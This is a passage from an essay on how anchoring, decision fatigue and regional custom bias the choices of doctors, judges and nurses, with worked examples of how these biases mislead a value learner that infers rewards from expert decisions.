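Ly and colleagues anticipated much of this. They adjusted for prior admissions, heart rate, cancer and other recorded differences, and compared patients seen by the same doctor, so a doctor's habit of testing less could not produce the gap. The adjustments reduced the gap only from 5.2 points to 4.6. When they matched patients to make the two groups more alike, the smaller sample gave similar but less precise results.

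These checks cannot account for what the records leave out. The data held only four of the seven items in the Wells score, a standard checklist for clot risk, and lacked signs such as coughing up blood. A nurse might also have recognised a patient who came in with heart failure every few months. The 30-day clot rates answer this objection better, because a hidden difference in clot risk should show up in them whether or not anyone recorded its cause. This reasoning depends on a clot continuing to cause symptoms until someone finds it. If some clots in the less-tested group were never found, that group's true risk was higher than it looks, and the case against the doctors is stronger.

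Doctors may have been responding to the patient rather than the note. Patients who believe their heart is causing their symptoms may tell both the nurse and the doctor, and Ly and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. They also think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. The study is good evidence that something about these visits made doctors less likely to order a test, even though clots were not correspondingly less common, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

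### Experiments that randomise the anchor

Experiments can assign anchors at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Both groups gave higher valuations when shown a higher list price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reported an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. The index is the gap between the average estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. At 67%, raising the list price by $10,000 raises the agents' average estimate by $6,700.

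A list price usually carries information, since sellers know something about their own homes. A real estate agent who relies on it may be following a rule that works well in most cases and fails in this study only because the researchers had made the number meaningless.

Many experiments on judges have the same weakness, which is that the judges could have inferred something about the case from the anchor. In one experiment described in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked US federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, but they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who never saw it. In another experiment,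 the plaintiff mentioned a similar case on a television court show. When the plaintiff also gave the amount awarded on the show, $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that almost all of these numbers could have been informative. For example, a defendant who files such a motion may really believe that the claim is worth little.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, therefore used plainly irrelevant numbers. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. Judges and prosecutors averaging 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation and were told the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. In case some had not believed the number was random, the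 researchers had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by rolling dice, which were loaded to give three or nine. Lawyers who rolled the higher number also gave longer sentences, although 79% of the lawyers called the number irrelevant to their decision.

According to Englich, the experienced judges in this line of research were as biased in their sentencing as junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling more certain of their decisions. A learner that treated an expert's confidence as a sign of a high rationality parameter β would therefore give these judges too much weight.

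Nearly random anchors also occur in real courts. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges whose sentences shifted with mistakes on the forms used to calculate a recommended sentence. These mistakes had nothing to do with the offender, but a judge who was unaware of them had every reason to trust the form.

### How large the effect is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies that had a group with no anchor, the anchor shifted decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. If decisions follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a high anchor would choose a higher number than 72% of those who saw none. In studies without such a group, the average effect was 0.91. Both figures may be too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that some weaker results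 had gone unpublished. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect, which seems to conflict with Englich's finding that expertise makes no difference.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from across the social sciences, reports an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished studies. This average covers the whole literature and is not an estimate for experts. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate.

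The result for random numbers makes the dice experiment a weaker guide to how experts generally behave. The result for incentives partly supports the noisy-rational model, which predicts fewer errors when more is at stake. But emergency doctors looking for a deadly clot still tested a third fewer patients, despite the high stakes. The anchors to worry about are probably those that look informative, like a triage note, and these are also the hardest for a learner to correct for.

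It is less clear that a diagnosis acts as an anchor in the way a number does. Replying to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research had concentrated on numerical anchors and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a suggested diagnosis may instead trigger confirmation bias, in which doctors look for evidence that supports the suggestion and discount the rest. The extra blood tests for heart failure fit that account. The difference matters for modelling the bias, because a fixed shift towards the anchor might be a fair approximation of simple anchoring, but a doctor who discounts contrary evidence makes a bigger error the more of it there is.

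### What a value learner infers from anchored choices

Suppose that 30% of an expert's choices carry a push of −1 towards option B and the rest carry none. As before, β is 1 and A is truly better by 0.5. The expert picks A 62.2% of the time without the push and 37.8% of the time with it, so the overall share is

0.7 × 62.2% + 0.3 × 37.8% ≈ 54.9%

A learner that doesn't account for the push infers that A is better than B by ln(0.549/0.451), or about 0.20. A machine using this estimate will correctly choose A over B. But if an added drawback lowers A's value by 0.3, the machine will choose B, even though the expert would still prefer A. If the push affected more than half of the choices, the learner would wrongly infer that B is better.

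In the emergency departments, the note named heart failure in so few visits that pooling all visits nearly hides the effect. Suppose each clot test carries a loss of 1 and each missed clot a loss of k. Assume for simplicity that every patient has a 1.1% risk of a clot and that β is 3, a value chosen only for illustration. The log-odds of testing are then 3(0.011k − 1). When the note does not name heart failure, the testing rate is 13.4%, which implies that a missed clot is about 34 times as bad as a test. The pooled rate of 13.2% also gives about 34.

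A learner that lets the reward vary between patients gets a worse answer. From the 8.8% rate, it infers that a missed clot is only 20 times as bad as a test when the note names heart failure, which would mean that doctors care roughly 40% less about missed clots in these patients. A machine acting on this reward would test patients with a 4% risk if their notes gave only "shortness of breath", but not if the notes named heart failure. The extra flexibility, which usually helps a model fit its data, here lets the learner mistake the doctors' bias for a difference in what they value.

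Leaving the note out of the data does not prevent this. Patients whose notes name heart failure have more prior admissions, so the learner can assign the lower value to patients with many admissions instead. It would then apply that value to all such patients, including those whose doctors were never anchored.

### Correcting for a recorded anchor

If the data show which choices followed an anchor, the learner can fit its effect separately. Let z be 1 when the anchor was present and 0 otherwise:

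log-odds of A = βΔ + cz

In the example, the choices made without the anchor give Δ = 0.5. The choices made with it have log-odds of −0.5, so c = −1. The learner discards c as bias and keeps the correct value of Δ.

This works only if the anchor carries no real information. Suppose that its presence also signals a real change, δ, in how much better A is. The fitted effect is then

c = βδ + b

and the choices reveal only the sum. Three very different situations produce the same data:

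| True difference when the anchor is present | Push | Choices of A | Estimate after discarding c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 0.5 |

In the last row, the expert was unbiased because the anchor was useful evidence that B was better. The learner discarded that evidence and would have done better to take the expert's choices at face value.

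Some early information should have a lasting effect. Martínez and Martínez note that doctors estimate risks more accurately when they start from the base rate of a disease, which is itself an anchor. So the learner needs evidence other than the choices themselves to separate δ from b.

Outcomes can supply some of it. The 30-day clot rates suggest that a note naming heart failure carries little information about clots, but they don't rule out some. At the bottom of the 95% interval, the clot rate for these patients would be about 0.87% instead of 1.1%. With the same illustrative values, unbiased doctors would then test 10.9% of them, which would account for about half of the fall from 13.4% to 8.8%. Clot rates also don't measure the harm that testing can do. If contrast scans are riskier for people with advanced heart failure, doctors may be right to test them less at the same risk of a clot.

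The data may also miss some anchors. If patients' own words steered the doctors, the doctors were also anchored in some visits with only "shortness of breath" in the note. In the 30% example, if the data identify only half of the anchored choices, the learner estimates the difference at 0.32 instead of 0.5.

In the kind of controlled experiment Ly and Song would welcome, researchers could attach heart-failure notes to written cases at random. The notes would then carry no information, δ would be zero, and c would equal the push. But doctors who have learned to trust triage notes would still respond to them, just as estate agents respond to list prices. The measured push would include this trust, some of which is justified in a real emergency department, so a learner that subtracted the whole push from hospital records would correct too much.

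## Fatigue and time of day

Tiredness could affect every decision an expert makes late in a shift, whereas an anchor affects only the choices that follow it. Decision fatigue is the idea that making one decision after another wears people down, so they increasingly choose whatever takes the least effort. If that is right, tired experts err systematically towards the easy option. If tiredness only makes them careless, it adds random error, which a lower β would describe.

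Most studies infer tiredness from the time of day or the number of cases an expert has already handled, rather than measuring it directly. This works only if the cases at the end of the day resemble those at the start.

### Parole rulings before and after a meal

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. Refusing a request keeps the prisoner where they are, and it took the judges an average of 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 minutes for granting one. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on refusal.

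A lower β does not easily explain this pattern, because the success rate fell well below 50% even among similar prisoners. Among men with no previous prison terms, the judges granted 52% to 63% of the requests heard in the first three places of a session, depending on how long the men had served, and 9% to 27% of those heard in the last three.

The result depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because the order depended on when lawyers arrived and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disagreed after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for having a lawyer. Glöckner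 (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

Glöckner also thought the effect was implausibly large. A fall from 65% to 5% is a 35-fold change in the odds, or 1.96 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested whether mental effort weakens later self-control, they found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

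He then simulated a judge who never makes mistakes or gets tired. The judge has about an hour before each break and does not start a case that looks too long to finish. Deserving requests take longer, so the judge puts more of them off until the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of deserving requests would fit, compared with 46% of the others. Deserving requests make up 36% of all cases but only about 13% of those the judge can still hear. In the simulation, the success rate fell from about 45% to almost nothing.

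Glöckner accepts that this kind of planning cannot explain everything. It doesn't account for the high success rate first thing in the morning, and the judges may not have been able to guess how long a case would take. When he simulated judges without that foresight, the drop was only about 15 percentage points, and it appeared only because he followed the original study in discarding the last 5% of cases in each session.

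Newer data from the same boards suggest a real but smaller effect. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session, a 3.5-fold change in the odds and a tenth of the change in the original study. Having a lawyer did not explain the decline, and prisoners heard early and late in a session were similar on 11 other recorded characteristics. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so an independent replication would still be useful.

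Meier and colleagues also offer evidence about which rulings were mistakes. They checked whether the prisoners had returned to prison by 2013. They estimate that when a lucky place in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point, the chance of return fell by 0.6 points. This assumes that the place in the queue affected reoffending only through the ruling. If that is true and the judges wanted to reduce reoffending, they were too strict late in the session, and a learner should give more weight to their early rulings. The rulings alone could not have shown this, because judges who are too lenient when fresh would produce the same pattern of rulings.

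### Doctors' decisions by the hour

American studies had found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested a broader prediction on 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian GPs. They expected tired GPs to prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for, because agreeing is easier than explaining a refusal, and fewer preventive drugs, which take effort to remember and explain.

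| Drug | Predicted change | Change in odds after 15 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Up | +8.7% |
| Opioids | Up | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (for anxiety and insomnia) | Up | −6.3% |
| Statins (to prevent heart disease) | Down | −21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Down | −25.0% |

Three of the five predictions held, and they held again in a separate sample from 2000 to 2003. The fall in benzodiazepine prescribing did not recur in that sample. Before any adjustment, GPs prescribed antibiotics to 10% of their first patients of the day and 16.6% of their fortieth, and statins to 4.7% and 1.9% respectively.

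Antibiotic prescribing rose while statin prescribing fell, so a general tendency to prescribe less cannot explain the results, but appointment scheduling might. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patient and GP characteristics, weekday, season and year, but not for the reason for the visit. If patients on long-term drugs book routine reviews for the morning and people with new infections take the remaining slots, antibiotic prescribing would rise and statin prescribing would fall even if GPs did not tire. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that scheduling could bias studies like theirs. The timing is also odd for a fatigue effect, since antibiotic prescribing rose most between the first five patients and the next five.

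The Australian data did not record which prescriptions were appropriate, so these totals could not distinguish random error from a tendency to choose the easy option, even if the patients had been identical all day.

A much larger study, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It examined 2,012,297 visits to 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. The table gives the percentage of visits that led to each decision. The last two rows cover only patients who had the condition named.

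| Decision | 08:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from specific duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for a respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray for back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Gutman and colleagues interpret the first three rows as decision fatigue. In their view, tired doctors save effort and side with the army, so they grant less sick leave and fewer exemptions and send more soldiers to hospital. Antibiotics and X-rays showed no consistent trend, although the researchers had chosen them because earlier work suggested they were sensitive to fatigue.

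The database had no measure of how ill the soldiers were. Soldiers who wake up with a fever may go to the clinic first thing, while more of those who come at four in the afternoon may have been hurt that day. With two million visits, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to differences between morning and afternoon patients.

Doctors also differ from one another. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 American doctors. Sixteen ordered more tests per visit in the first hour, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. But only four doctors showed a statistically significant difference, and one of those four ordered more tests in the last hour, rising from about 15 per visit to more than 21. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and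 effects of decision fatigue* (2026) nevertheless cites findings like these as evidence that people decide better in the first half of the day.

### Reading scans

Scans make it easier to tell whether experts are getting worse, because later records often show who was ill. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts did not find fewer cancers as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. But the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. Most of the drop was in false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

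Two experts read each woman's mammograms independently, and in one half of the original trial they read the same batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, even though the cases one expert read late were those the other read early, so case mix cannot explain this result.

Time on task changed these experts' decisions in a consistent direction but did not make them worse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the readers became more reluctant to recall women, rather than better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A learner that fitted a separate reward to each stage of a session would wrongly infer that readers care less about missed cancers after 200 cases than after ten. In Norway the same reluctance may have led readers to miss more cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million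 readings there and found that correct recalls and false alarms both became less common later in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put the fall over the first 100 cases at 5% for cancers found and 19% for false alarms.

Unlike the English readers, hospital staff on long shifts cannot stop when they like. *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Senior colleagues later found major errors in 2% of the reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier reports. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major errors late in shifts. However, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023) found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts, though it covered only 1,006 X-rays and 99 errors.

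Under the noisy-rational model, a fall in β of only about 15% would raise the error rate from 1% to 2%, if the cases are equally hard.

### The Swedish nurses

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest test of decision fatigue. It studied a Swedish telephone advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the four authors had earlier reported an apparent case of decision fatigue in surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last. For the 2025 study, the team used one set of calls to decide what to look for and where. A journal then accepted their plan before they had access to the test data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

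In the raw data, nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 08:00, 19.3% around 18:00 and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think it would be wrong to attribute this rise to decision fatigue, because the mix of callers and the availability of local clinics also change over the day. They remark that someone could have made the case for fatigue in good faith.

Andersson and colleagues compared tired and rested nurses who were taking the same kinds of calls. On weekday afternoons, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken 25.6 calls, while afternoon nurses had averaged 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls. New calls went to either group more or less at random. They also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using busy periods with at least five calls on each side of the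 break and no more than five minutes between calls.

The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose their personal default, the rating each nurse gave most often to that type of call.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls (nurses) | Effect of being tired (95% interval) | Odds for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Chose default | 6,158 (135) | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
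| Overlapping shifts | Urgency | 9,648 (143) | +0.05 SD (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 to 1 |
| Before and after breaks | Chose default | 2,779 (73) | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |
| Before and after breaks | Urgency | 3,794 (75) | −0.04 SD (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 to 1 |

SD stands for standard deviations. The last column shows how many times more likely the data are if tiredness has no effect than if it has the predicted one. This ratio is above 22 in all four tests, and the estimates around breaks are in the opposite direction from the prediction.

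These odds depend on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis allows. Andersson and colleagues allowed for very large effects, with a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 4, and against that hypothesis a small effect counts as evidence for no effect. The urgency estimate from the overlapping shifts is nearly two standard errors above zero. If the alternative covers small effects, mostly below the 0.2 standard deviations that the study was designed to detect, the same estimate gives roughly even odds. The intervals are a safer guide. In the overlapping shifts, they allow tiredness to raise urgency by at most about 0.10 standard deviations, or a seventh of a step on the scale, which is far less than the effects in the earlier literature.

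Andersson and colleagues list several other limits. They studied one organisation, whose nurses had decision-support software to guide them. The researchers did not ask nurses how tired they were, and they inferred shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. The sample was smaller than planned, so the test of defaults around breaks fell slightly short of its target statistical power. They do not rule out a weaker effect or one that appears only in some settings. Studies that measure tiredness directly tend to be very small. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (2026) followed only five intensive-care doctors, who reported their fatigue three times a shift.

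### Habit and the cost of attention

Andersson and colleagues took their predictions from rational inattention, an economic theory in which paying attention is costly and people spend it where it is worth most. In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that someone who does this chooses according to

P(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, which plays the same part as the reward r(a) in the noisy-rational model. λ is the effort that attention takes, and p0(a) is the probability that the expert would choose a out of habit, without looking at the case. The expert decides on the merits of the case when λ is small and follows habit when λ is very large. Andersson and colleagues treat tiredness as a rise in λ.

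If p0 is the same for every option, it cancels out, and what remains is the noisy-rational model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise habit acts as a push. For two options,

log-odds of A = ln(p0(A)/p0(B)) + (u(A) − u(B))/λ

Suppose a nurse has a default with p0 = 0.8, and for a particular call the default is worse than the alternative by 1. At λ = 1, the default has a weight of 0.8 × exp(−1), or 0.294, and the alternative has a weight of 0.2. The nurse chooses the default 0.294/0.494 of the time, or 60%. At λ = 0.5 the same calculation gives 35%. Now suppose a learner knows λ and sets β to 1/λ, but ignores the habit:

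| Cost of attention, λ | Nurse chooses the default | Inferred value of default minus alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 35% | −0.31 |
| 1 | 60% | +0.39 |
| 2 | 71% | +1.77 |

The true difference is −1 in every row. The learner underestimates its size when the nurse is fresh and gets the sign wrong once λ exceeds about 0.72. Without the habit, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 would increase the share of default choices only from 12% to 27%, and the learner would estimate the difference correctly at both values.

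The rested nurse usually picks the alternative and the tired nurse usually picks the default. Even if β varies over the shift, no single reward can explain both patterns unless β turns negative.

The example holds p0 fixed. In the full theory, p0 is the share of all cases in which the expert picks each option, and it shifts towards the option that is best on average as attention takes more effort. A fixed p0 is a reasonable simplification if the habit took years to form and the tiredness lasts an afternoon.

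It also reveals a gap in the Swedish test. Tiredness makes the nurse choose the default more often when it is wrong but less often when it is right. If the default is better by 1, the nurse chooses it 97% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 92% at λ = 1. If the default is right for four calls in five, doubling λ raises the overall share of default choices only from 84% to 85%, which multiplies the odds by 1.06, even though the nurse's errors nearly double, from 10% of calls to 19%.

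A ratio of 1.06 is well inside the interval that Andersson and colleagues found for overlapping shifts. Average urgency could hide errors in the same way, if tired nurses overrate some calls and underrate others. Detecting such errors would require an independent record of how urgent each call was, which the study did not have. Its results are good evidence against a large shared drift towards higher ratings or personal defaults, but they do not show that tired nurses are as reliable as rested ones.

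### Correcting for the hour

A learner that assumes a constant β may thus be wrong about tired experts, but one that corrects for the time of day can do more harm. On the Swedish advice line, the log-odds of a top urgency rating rose by 0.43 between 08:00 and midnight. A learner might treat the morning as the rested baseline and remove this increase as fatigue. If the increase is due to sicker callers instead, a machine trained on the corrected ratings would give the top rating to 14.8% of midnight callers rather than 21.1%, and about 63 in every 1,000 of them would lose a rating they needed.

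As with triage notes, bias cannot be distinguished from real differences between patients using the choices alone. Fitting a separate β for each hour does not solve this problem, because a run of harder cases late in the day looks like carelessness. This applies both to doctors and to people who rate AI answers in long sessions.

Some systems correct for fatigue before anyone has measured its effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a program to decide whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image in a series. They assumed that the expert warms up briefly and then tires with each further case. In one of their curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The program outperformed methods that ignore fatigue, and it also worked with fatigue curves that were not used in training.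 But all of the experts' fatigue was simulated, so the results show how much the correction helps if people tire in roughly this way. The English mammogram readers became more accurate over a session, so a program that assumed the opposite would take cases away from them when they were most accurate. The simulated experts also make errors at random, with every wrong label equally likely, so the simulation leaves out any tendency to choose a default.

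A safer correction would compare tired and rested experts only on the same cases, as in the overlapping shifts or the batches that two experts read in opposite orders. From the overlapping shifts, a learner would estimate that tiredness adds 0.07 of a step to urgency ratings, so it would leave the midnight ratings almost unchanged.

Such comparisons could also help to infer what experts want. Under the rational-inattention formula with a fixed habit, an expert becomes more likely to choose an option as they tire only if it is the worse one. In the example, the default's log-odds rise from −0.61 to +0.39 as λ goes from 0.5 to 1. If the learner knew both values of λ, it could infer from that rise of 1 that the default is worse by exactly 1, without measuring the habit separately. In practice nobody knows λ, but the learner could still tell from the direction of the change which option the expert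 considers better, provided that the cases are the same and tiredness has not changed the habit.

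## Regional custom and differences in skill

Tired and rested nurses on overlapping shifts take the same calls for the same service, but most records of expert choices come from many experts in different places, who often treat similar cases differently. Health researchers call this practice variation. Doctors who share a goal may still choose differently because they hold different beliefs about what a treatment achieves, often shared with their colleagues, or because they read the same case with different accuracy. A learner could easily mistake these differences for differences in what the doctors want, and conclude that a doctor who orders more scans must worry more about missing a disease.

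### Spending and beliefs in American regions

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, spends twice as much per person in some regions as in others, even among patients whose records look similar (Finkelstein and Gentzkow, 2026, *Re-Examining Geographic Variation in Health and Health Care*). A learner that fitted a separate reward to each region would infer that doctors in Miami, where spending is high, value treatment more than doctors in Minneapolis do.

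In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues tested several explanations by sending doctors written descriptions of patients and asking what they would do. All the doctors in a specialty read the same descriptions, so differences between patients could not explain differences in the doctors' answers. One patient was a 75-year-old with the most severe grade of heart failure, already on the best available medication. Guidelines at the time recommended against implanting a defibrillator in such patients, and Medicare refused to pay for it. Even so, 62% of cardiologists said they would recommend one most of the time or always. Only 29% would usually discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort, although as many as half of such patients die within a year.

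Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they consistently discussed palliative care. About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys. The researchers compared the answers of 985 doctors with Medicare spending in 74 regions. The shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors asked patients to come back, explained 62% of the regional variation in spending over the last two years of life. Spending was about 12% higher in a region where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher.

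A separate survey asked 1,516 patients in the same regions what they would want. Many wanted more care than they needed, and 73% would have liked a heart test that their doctor thought unnecessary. But patients' answers alone explained only 20% of the variation, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the share explained from 62% to at most 66%.

From these results, Cutler and colleagues calculated that doctors' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence account for 35% of end-of-life spending and 12% of spending on heart-attack patients. They rightly call the calculation conjectural. It assumes a country with no cowboys, where every doctor is a comforter and follows the guidelines on return visits. In the average region only 37% of doctors were comforters, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond typical conditions. It also assumes that the beliefs reflected in the doctors' answers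 cause the spending and aren't merely correlated with it. Doctors in sicker regions might have answered with their own patients in mind, but doctors in the poorest quarter of regions were, if anything, slightly less likely to ask for an early return visit.

### How much of the variation comes from doctors

Studies of people who move between regions find a larger role for patients. When a patient moves from a high-spending region to a low-spending one, their spending should fall to the local level if the place explains the whole difference, and stay the same if the patient does. Using this method, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, attributed 40% to 50% of regional variation to patients.

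This conflicts less with the surveys than it seems. The figure from movers covers patients' health as well as their wishes, whereas Cutler and colleagues focused on spending near the end of life, when nearly everyone is very ill. They also concede that their survey may have measured patients' preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs. When they looked at all Medicare spending, patients' wish for comfort did have a significant effect on it.

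In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) used moves by both patients and doctors to separate doctors' influence from that of their surroundings. When a doctor moves, the amount of care they give each patient shifts only about 40% of the way towards the local average. The researchers attribute about half of regional differences to patients, at least a third to how intensively doctors treat similar patients, and less than 15% to other features of local health care, such as hospital capacity. Part of the doctors' share exists only because some regions have more specialists. Differences between doctors in the same specialty account for about 20% of the regional variation.

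Custom could be part of two of these shares. If a doctor keeps a habit from one region after moving to another, the habit counts as part of the doctor's own intensity, but if the doctor adopts the new colleagues' habits, those count as part of the surroundings, which in this study include local norms. Cardiologists seem to adapt more than most doctors. Badinski and colleagues found that differences between individual cardiologists explain little of the regional variation in heart care, perhaps because treatment depends on which hospitals have the right equipment.

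A cardiologist who starts treating patients more aggressively after moving to Miami probably doesn't care more about their survival than before. The new hospital may have better equipment, the patients may be sicker, or colleagues may expect more aggressive treatment. A value learner that fitted one reward function to the cardiologist's decisions before the move and another to those after it would attribute the difference to a change in values, whichever explanation was true.

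### Mistaken beliefs and unusual values

Even differences that persist when doctors move may not reflect different values. Badinski and colleagues say that how intensively a doctor treats patients may reflect preferences, skill or beliefs about what works, and their method does not separate the three.

Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the differences between individual doctors to belief, but they reached that conclusion by elimination. They measured how doctors were paid, what kind of practice they worked in and how far they gave way to colleagues, patients and fear of lawsuits. Together, these factors explained 16% or less of the differences. The unexplained part could also reflect values. A cardiologist who values trying everything might recommend a defibrillator despite knowing that it seldom helps such patients.

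The difference determines what a machine should do. A doctor may perform a procedure only because they overestimate its chance of success. A learner that assumes the doctor knows the true chance will exaggerate how much the doctor values success. It made a similar mistake about the doctor who halved every estimate of sepsis risk. A machine that had accurate medical knowledge but acted on this inferred value would keep performing the procedure, although the doctor would stop after learning the true chance.

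Among 560,392 Medicare patients with heart attacks, Cutler and colleagues found that spending was higher in regions with more cowboys, but survival after a year was not significantly different. This rules out the defence that the aggressive doctors do more because they are better at it.

The newest evidence covers all of Medicare. Finkelstein and Gentzkow estimated how much living in each region raises a person's medical spending and life expectancy, using people who moved so that differences between residents would not distort the comparison. Regions that raise spending more do not raise life expectancy more, and the study leaves open why. The extra care may achieve little, or some regions may have less productive health systems that spend more to achieve the same result. In the second case, an extra treatment in Miami might still do its patient a lot of good, and Miami's doctors would be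 right to provide it.

### Why averaging within a region does not help

Averaging over many experts is the usual remedy for individual error, and it works well for some errors. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists differ consistently in how they perceive the same image, and that these differences can outweigh what the radiologists have in common. Averaging the readings of several radiologists would cancel much of this variation.

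It cannot cancel an error that the whole group shares. Let g be the push that a region's custom gives to all its doctors, and h the push from one doctor's own habits:

log-odds of A = βΔ + g + h

Over many doctors in the region, h averages out but g does not, so the learner infers a difference of Δ + g/β. A strong enough custom therefore reverses the inferred preference, as one expert's bias did earlier, but now the choices of a thousand doctors seem to confirm it. Discarding the doctors who depart from the local consensus would make the learner more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

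Where the doctors come from matters more than how many there are. Suppose that customs vary between regions and personal habits vary between doctors, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a national average of zero. With many choices from each doctor, an estimate based on 100 doctors in one region has a typical error of 1.00, compared with 0.14 for one based on a single doctor from each of 100 regions.

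Cutler and colleagues found that doctors' answers varied between regions by far more than chance would produce, but nothing guarantees that errors from regional custom cancel out across a country. In a national sample, 62% of cardiologists would usually recommend the defibrillator. If the guidelines were right about these patients, most of the cardiologists usually chose the wrong treatment, and by Skalse and Abate's condition, the noisy-rational model can then no longer be relied on to identify the best policy. A learner trained on cardiologists from all over the country would still infer that the defibrillator was better.

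### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

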